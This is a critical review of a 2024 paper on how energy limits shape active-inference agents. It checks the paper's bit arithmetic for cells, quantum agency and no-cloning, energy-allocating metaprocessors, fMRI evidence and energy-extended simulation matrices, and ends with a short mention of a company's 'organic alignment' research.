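Cells use energy to keep some of their information. Arunachalam and Lin (2024), in *The information gain limit of biomolecular computation*, divide the power a molecular system uses into a part for changing its state and a part for maintaining it. Two proteins that bind and separate at equilibrium need no power for maintenance. But if one enzyme keeps tagging a protein with phosphate while another keeps removing the tag, the cell has to supply ATP constantly, even when no signal arrives. In human-made computers the maintenance part is usually negligible. So Fields and Levin have a point that cells use energy to maintain their state, but the amount depends on how hard the cell drives each reaction and can't be calculated by multiplying stored bits by a clock rate.

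### The energy budget of a cell

Fields and Levin apply the same method to cells. They estimate how many bits describe the shapes of all a cell's proteins, at about 1,000 bits per protein, and how many describe their positions, at one bit for each protein-sized space in the cell. They then divide the cell's power by the Landauer limit to get the maximum number of bits it could rewrite per second. For Proteobacteria, a large group of bacteria, they estimate 2.6 billion bits for shape, 36 million for position and a maximum of 6.7 million bits rewritten per second.

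They then multiply the two numbers of bits, which gives 9.4 × 10¹⁶, but the numbers of bits for independent variables should be added. Three coins have 8 possible states and four coins have 16, so together they have 8 × 16 = 128 states, which take 3 + 4 = 7 bits to describe, not 3 × 4 = 12. The proteins therefore need about 2.64 billion bits, and the bacterium could rewrite them once every six or seven minutes, rather than once every 450 years as stated in the preprint.

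| Cell | Bits per second it can afford | Highest rate in the preprint | Highest rate with bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteobacteria | 6.7 million | 7.1 × 10⁻¹¹ Hz | 0.0025 Hz |
| Amoeba | 3.3 trillion | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ Hz | 0.0032 Hz |
| Average human cell | 500 million | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ Hz | 0.00024 Hz |
| Human cortical neuron | 250 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² Hz | 0.12 Hz |

Cells signal about a thousand times a second. Fields and Levin conclude that cells' energy budgets are too small for fully classical processing at that rate by factors of 10¹³ to 10¹⁹. With the bits added, the shortfall is still a factor of about 8,000 to 4 million. Fields and Levin note that none of the cells could manage even one update a second for protein shape alone. They also write in the abstract of the version published in *BioSystems* that energy budgets fall "orders of magnitude short".

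Fields and Levin make a second slip, in the opposite direction. They say that if each amino acid had only three possible positions, a protein of 333 amino acids would need about 10 bits. Ten bits are enough for 333 × 3 states, but the protein would have 3³³³ states, which take 528 bits. This doesn't affect their tables, which use the larger figure of 1,000.

Even the corrected shortfall shows little, because it relies on the same assumption as the laptop calculation. Proteins jiggle constantly because water molecules keep hitting them, and at equilibrium this takes no fuel. The proteins in a boiled egg also jiggle, but they have no metabolism, so this method would put their highest classical rate at zero and imply that they are quantum too.

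Fields and Levin do draw that sort of conclusion about living cells. They propose that information inside a cell is classical only at membranes and other internal boundaries, and that everything in between is a quantum process. The usual estimates of decoherence, the loss of quantum behaviour through contact with the surroundings, conflict with this. One such estimate, in their own paper, is that a protein's position becomes classical at the nanometre scale in about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. They reply that these estimates treat collisions as independent, which is unrealistic in the structured water around a protein. The objection is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that decoherence needs fuel. Their hypothesis predicts that sister cells may stay entangled for a while after cell division, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

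### Whether an agent can think for free

The 2024 formula doesn't require cells to be quantum inside. Its lowest case, f(n) = n, assumes a purely quantum interior, but the energy saving comes from reversibility, and classical computation can be reversible too, as the copying experiment shows on a tiny scale. So f(n) = n, like a frictionless wheel, is an idealisation either way.

A purely quantum interior might also be unable to support agency. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) say that an agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They argue that a system with no classical parts cannot meet all three requirements, mainly because it cannot copy information freely.

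The obstacle is the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a machine copies a qubit in state |0⟩ to give |0⟩|0⟩, and one in state |1⟩ to give |1⟩|1⟩. A qubit can also be in a superposition, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Quantum processes act on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine turns this into a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩. Two copies would be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which also contains |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ terms. The two results match only if a or b is zero. A quantum rabbit therefore couldn't copy an unknown state of the world into its model, or copy the model to compare bolting with staying put. It could move the state from the world into its model, but the model would then describe a state the world was no longer in.

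Imperfect copies don't help much. If a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, each copy in the best possible pair scores 5/6, and the best possible score per copy falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows.

Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the environment supplies as many identical copies as the agent wants. The agent can now test each action, but it still can't reliably choose the best. In one of their examples, the agent's goal is a qubit in state |0⟩, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it. Leaving it alone would score 0.75. The circuit that tests both options and acts on the result scores only 0.625, because the result is a superposition and the circuit partly carries out both actions.

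Adlam and colleagues don't cite Fields, and they cite Levin only for the idea that even memories can count as agents, which they give as an example of a broader notion of agency than their own. The 2024 paper came out more than a year before their argument and so doesn't answer it, but its framework allows several replies.

One reply is that the agent's records are classical. In this framework, an agent can copy whatever it reads or writes on its boundary, because that information is classical. The 2021 paper on quantum systems also put the agent's memory on the boundary, and a composite agent has further boundaries between its parts. An agent could therefore use these records to deliberate, although writing them would take boundary space and energy. This reply works for the formula, but it gives the quantum interior a smaller role.

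Fields and colleagues' account also allows the agent to think classically, since f(n) can be larger than n, but the agent then uses more energy. It might not need the extra energy, because Adlam and colleagues allow an exception. If the agent knows in advance which set of perfectly distinguishable states its environment will use, a reversible circuit can copy those states exactly and pick the best action every time. Adlam and colleagues call this the classical limit of quantum agency. Their argument therefore rules out agents without a classical basis for their information, but not agents that compute reversibly.

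The last reply is to define agency less strictly. Under the free energy principle, a system only has to behave as if it were predicting its surroundings, which a thermostat or a bacterium can do without comparing plans. But Fields and colleagues also want to explain how a shortage of fuel changes an animal's planning, and planning is what Adlam and colleagues mean by agency.

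## Whether controlling energy explains how agents behave

The wrong efficiency figures change the estimate of how many joules an agent needs, but any agent can run short, so whether a model of an agent should include energy is still an open question. Fields and colleagues argue that a shortage limits how much an agent can compute, so whatever allots the energy also controls what the agent does.

Suppose a rabbit listens for foxes and looks for clover, and each process handles 1,024 bits a round. Each needs 5,120 units of energy under the binary-tree formula, with one unit equal to the Landauer limit. If the rabbit has only 6,000 units a round, it can't run both processes at once, so they must take turns. Something must switch the energy between them, and a boundary must stop the idle process from drawing on it. Fields and colleagues conclude that any system whose processes take turns for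 lack of energy is composite, even if they could have run together in one atomic system with enough energy.

The rabbit has other ways to stay within its energy budget. It could listen and look at the same time with about 640 bits each, or save energy and run both processes at full resolution every other round. Alternating between listening and looking is best when a coarse result is useless. Fields and colleagues give the example of recognising a particular person, which takes many bits and therefore more energy.

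### Control takes at least two parts

According to the paper's Theorem 2, "only composite systems can control thermodynamic free energy flows". Fields and colleagues take it as clear that composite systems can do this, so they only have to show that atomic systems can't. For an atomic system's single QRF to be a well-defined computation, every term in the formula for its energy use must have a definite value. Those values fix how much energy the system uses, so it can't adjust the amount.

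But a definite value need not be constant. A laptop processor that slows down as it heats up follows a definite rule, yet its energy use varies. To exclude such cases, Fields and colleagues would have to count each setting as a different QRF, and therefore as a different system, which would make the theorem true by definition.

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith also offer a deeper reason, that no system can measure its own boundary, not even a composite one. A composite system can overcome this limit only because one part can measure another, so it directly controls how energy moves between its parts, not how much comes in from outside.

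The theorem implies that a modeller who wants to represent a bacterium budgeting its energy must give the bacterium at least two parts. But modellers can often choose whether to treat a system as atomic, so the theorem doesn't show whether a real bacterium budgets its energy.

### The metaprocessor

Fields and colleagues call the part that allots energy a metaprocessor. They expect natural selection to favour one when energy is scarce and its availability changes slowly compared with the agent's other inputs. Their argument about how it must work has five steps:

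1. The metaprocessor connects to the fuel sector of every other part. It also has a sector of its own for taking in energy and giving off heat.
2. It is itself an active inference agent, and its environment is the outside world plus all the other parts. Its own goal is to predict that environment, but its job is to help the whole system predict the outside world.
3. These goals can conflict. If the other parts could get energy independently, the metaprocessor would be less able to prevent competition or deadlock between them. If it could observe the world directly, it would improve its own access to the world instead of the system's.
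4. It must therefore be the only route by which energy reaches the other parts, and they must be its only source of information about the world.
5. All it can learn is how the energy it gives out now relates to the energy it can expect later.

A rabbit's metaprocessor might learn that energy given to the sense of smell at dusk tends to be recovered as food, even though it would have no information about what clover is.

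The fourth step is the weakest. Fields and colleagues say that no other architecture prevents competition, but they don't consider building the right goal into the metaprocessor. Engineers do this with a phone's power manager, which can use the time of day or the owner's habits without pursuing goals of its own. The fifth step also depends on the wiring in the first. A metaprocessor that received signals from the ears as well as their energy use could learn about foxes, even though all its information would still come from other parts.

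A metaprocessor could have its own metaprocessor, but a finite hierarchy must have a top level. Fields and colleagues treat the metaprocessor at that level as atomic, so by Theorem 2 it can't manage its own energy supply. This argument doesn't apply to a network in which two parts regulate each other, because it has no top level.

### What the earlier proof covers

Fields and colleagues cite *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales* by Kuchling, Fields and Levin (2022) for the claim about natural selection. Its broader definition of a metaprocessor covers any component that regulates a lower-level process in the same system. A thermostat is a metaprocessor if it counts as part of the furnace. Another example is a slow chemical change in *E. coli* that adjusts the sensitivity of the faster switch the bacterium uses to steer.

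Kuchling and colleagues compare two ways of handling inputs, some of which change quickly and others slowly. An organism can process everything in every round, or it can process the slow inputs only when they change. The second way saves energy if

Δ < (1 − τ/τ₂) × n₂ × m × ε

Δ is the overhead, the energy needed to notice a change and switch to processing it. A round lasts τ, and the slow inputs change over a time τ₂. Each of the n₂ slow bits takes m steps to process, and ε is the energy per bit for each step.

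For example, a rabbit might use 200 bits for moving objects and 800 for a background that changes once every 100 rounds. At ten steps per bit, processing everything takes 10,000 ε a round, while processing the two separately takes 2,080 ε plus the overhead. Separate processing therefore uses less energy if the overhead is below 7,920 ε. If the rabbit has to check all 800 background bits for changes, at one step each, the overhead is 800 ε and separate processing still saves 7,120 ε. But if full processing also takes only one step per bit, the limit drops to 792 ε, which is less than the overhead, so separate processing no longer saves energy.

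Kuchling and colleagues then conclude that organisms with metaprocessors will "generically dominate" those without, but this leaves out the condition on overhead. Their formula for the advantage also adds the energy saved to 1 and compounds the sum over generations, which wrongly treats an amount of energy as a growth rate.

The result is about when to process information, and it gives no reason for all energy to pass through one component. It even counts against the 2024 design, whose metaprocessor detects only energy. The 2022 metaprocessor receives the same inputs as the process it regulates, and Kuchling and colleagues say it regulates better with more access to that process's internal state.

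### The dark room and the limits of curiosity

The dark-room problem is a standard objection to active inference. If agents try to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Fields and colleagues answer that the agent would starve. A metaprocessor that predicts the energy supply would direct energy towards finding food before that happened.

Existing models can make a simulated rabbit leave the room by giving it a preference for healthy blood sugar. Fields and colleagues want the agent's structure to produce this behavior instead. But predicting the food supply isn't enough to make the agent leave, because a supply that stays at zero is perfectly predictable. The metaprocessor also has to expect plenty of food, which is the same kind of built-in preference that the earlier models use. Fields and colleagues could correctly reply that evolution removes agents without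 this expectation, but that justifies the earlier models equally well.

In the 2024 paper, the metaprocessor also restricts exploration that doesn't tend to lead to energy, on the grounds that new information is worth something only if the agent can find the energy to use it. In standard active inference, as Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, an agent values a plan both for the information it should bring, which counts for its own sake, and for how well the expected observations match the agent's preferences. Kiefer takes nearly the opposite view to the 2024 paper, that exploration is at least as fundamental to agency as the pursuit of useful outcomes.

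Fields and colleagues mention one exception, species such as Pacific salmon that breed once and then die, which they say put sex ahead of energy to their detriment. The exception is wider, because a rabbit that nurses her young also uses energy she will never get back. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and energy matters only as a means to that end.

### Attention and blood flow in the brain

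Active inference usually treats attention as a change in precision, the weight an agent gives to a signal. A signal's weight doesn't always match the energy used to process it. For example, the fast pathway in human vision carries a coarse picture with relatively few bits, but the brain can still give it a high weight. Fields and colleagues accept this, and say that attention directs energy when the agent has to identify something accurately. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* makes the stronger claim that the simplest form of deliberate attention is to turn off the energy to processes that aren't producing useful information or action.

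The 2024 paper's "striking evidence" for the link is functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen near active neurons. These scans show that active regions receive more blood, but not that the extra blood makes them active. Physiologists attribute much of the increase to local signals. Active neurons and neighbouring cells release substances that widen nearby blood vessels. The brainstem helps regulate the blood supply to the whole brain through blood pressure and breathing, which is different from directing more blood to a particular region.

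The rise in blood flow to an active region also doesn't look like rationing, because it usually exceeds the rise in the region's oxygen use. This excess is why the scanner detects extra oxygen there. A demanding task typically raises the whole brain's energy use by only a few per cent, which could mean that the brain is already near its limit and can run only some processes at once. To show that a metaprocessor selects those processes, researchers would need to find that changes in supply precede and cause the changes in activity.

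### Adding energy to simulations

Many active inference simulations use matrices. One matrix, A, turns a belief into a predicted observation, and another, B, carries beliefs forward in time. If a rabbit's only beliefs are "fox" and "no fox", B is a two-by-two table of the chances that each situation will persist or change. Fields and colleagues extend B with rows and columns for energy, which gives it four blocks:

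| | From energy | From beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **To energy** | B′, how the energy supply changes | b′, how inference affects energy |
| **To beliefs** | b, how energy affects inference | B, the original matrix |

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith say that A can be extended in the same way. The energy block must also be rescaled, using the ratio of f(n)β for the fuel sector to f(n)β for the data sector. In principle, this would make it possible for a simulated rabbit to think less well when it is hungry, an effect that a preference for food can't produce.

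The proposal needs more work before anyone can run it. Fields and colleagues give the full matrix one row for each bit on the boundary, but a matrix that predicts states needs a row for each possible state, and ten bits have 1,024. The matrix also has to represent combinations of beliefs and energy levels, since a rabbit can be afraid and hungry at the same time. Ten beliefs and ten energy levels make 100 combinations, but the block layout has only 20 rows. Modellers have standard ways to handle combinations, so this is fixable, but the paper contains no worked example and no values for the two coupling blocks, b and b′.

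### Plants and predators

Fields and colleagues end by describing a trade-off they think every agent faces. An agent needs new information, memory of old information, and fuel to process both. All three take up space on its boundary, and a larger boundary means stronger interaction with the environment, which could destroy the agent.

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith use the control of energy to explain why organisms live so differently. Carnivores depend on food that is rare and hard to get, so they need a lot of boundary for both data and fuel, and they face high risk. The same is true of explorers of new territory. A plant in a stable climate has a predictable supply of light, so it can live passively at low risk. Animals that recognise and respond to many different objects need big brains and large energy budgets.

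The contrast is plausible, but many carnivores don't fit it. A web-building spider depends on prey that arrives unpredictably, yet it mostly sits still and uses little energy. Pythons can go months between meals. A rabbit eats grass, which is easy to find, but still has to watch constantly for predators. Ecologists already explain such differences by comparing the energy an animal gains from food with the energy and risk of getting it, without referring to boundaries.

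The paper also doesn't quantify the trade-off. It doesn't explain how to count the bits on a spider's boundary or how much danger each extra bit adds, so a supporter could always say that the spider has a small boundary after all. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) similarly criticises active inference in general for not expressing its link to energy as a ratio of information gained to energy used. With an independent measure of boundary size, biologists could compare related species whose food is more or less predictable. It would count against the account if species with scarcer, less predictable food didn't have larger boundaries or run greater risks.

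### Robots and other artificial agents

Fields and colleagues count both robots and simulations run on ordinary computers as agents that need fuel. They contrast living things with technologies designed to run on an effectively unlimited energy supply. That description fits a desktop computer better than a drone, whose energy use is limited by its battery.

A computer simulating a rabbit uses electricity, but none of it crosses the rabbit's simulated boundary, so the rabbit can't detect or control it. If the computer fails, someone can run the same program on another one. Fields and colleagues expect "mortal computers", whose software can't be separated from their hardware, to manage energy as organisms do. Such a machine would lose what it had learned if its hardware broke down, so it would have more reason to protect its energy supply.

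Engineers have proposed ways to handle scarce energy without a metaprocessor. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, describes a network of simple units that pass messages to their neighbours. Each unit computes only when its incoming messages change, and it can hold back messages that carry little information. When power runs low, the units exchange fewer messages and the agent's beliefs become less accurate, but the agent can still act on the best beliefs it has. De Vries says this adjustment needs no separate scheduler. The network is consistent with Theorem 2 because it has many parts, but it lacks the central control that Fields and colleagues expect. De Vries admits the engineering case is "largely unvalidated" beyond small experiments.

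The local approach doesn't fully replace a budget. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), by de Vries and colleagues, includes the rule that an agent should react to any chance to lower its VFE, "provided the agent's energy budget permits". The rule doesn't specify what checks the budget, or which reaction goes first when the agent lacks the energy for them all.

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) has a hypothesis closer to the metaprocessor. It predicts that a controller which divides computation between observing, acting and deliberating will outperform a fixed schedule with the same total budget, especially when task difficulty varies. Beating a fixed schedule would show that flexible allocation helps, but the controller would also need to beat a local system like de Vries's to show that allocation has to be central.

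Later papers that cite Fields and colleagues have made little use of their model. Kiefer cites them in a footnote on the two kinds of free energy and then sets the distinction aside. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, cite them for the idea that changing a belief always dissipates energy. In their simulations, an agent weighs how much it likes a belief, and how well the belief fits the evidence, against a penalty for moving away from its prior. When the penalty was small and evidence had little weight, two agents with the same prior and evidence but opposite preferences ended up with very different beliefs.

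But Hyland and Albarracin measure that cost as complexity, in nats, just as the 2013 account did. They say it is unclear how much the thermodynamic cost contributes to people's reluctance to change their minds. They also argue that gradual changes waste less energy than sudden ones, citing a result in which spreading a change over ten times as many steps cuts the minimum waste to a tenth. The 2024 formula implies the opposite. It counts energy for every bit in every round, so ten rounds of small revisions take ten times as much energy as one round with a large revision.

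Goldstein's later work at Softmax is about how agents come to share goals. Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment", in which interdependent individuals adopt the flourishing of their group as a common goal, as the cells of a body do. The company contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which a person or a set of rules controls an AI system, and argues that control works worst when the system is most capable. Softmax studies organic alignment by training groups of agents in simple game-like worlds. It has named Fields as a collaborator, and the introduction to its *research that inspires us* includes a question about "the fundamental thermodynamic limits on learning". Neither page presents organic alignment as an application of the 2024 paper. The paper's metaprocessor would also be an awkward model for organic alignment, because it controls the other parts of the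 system by controlling their energy.
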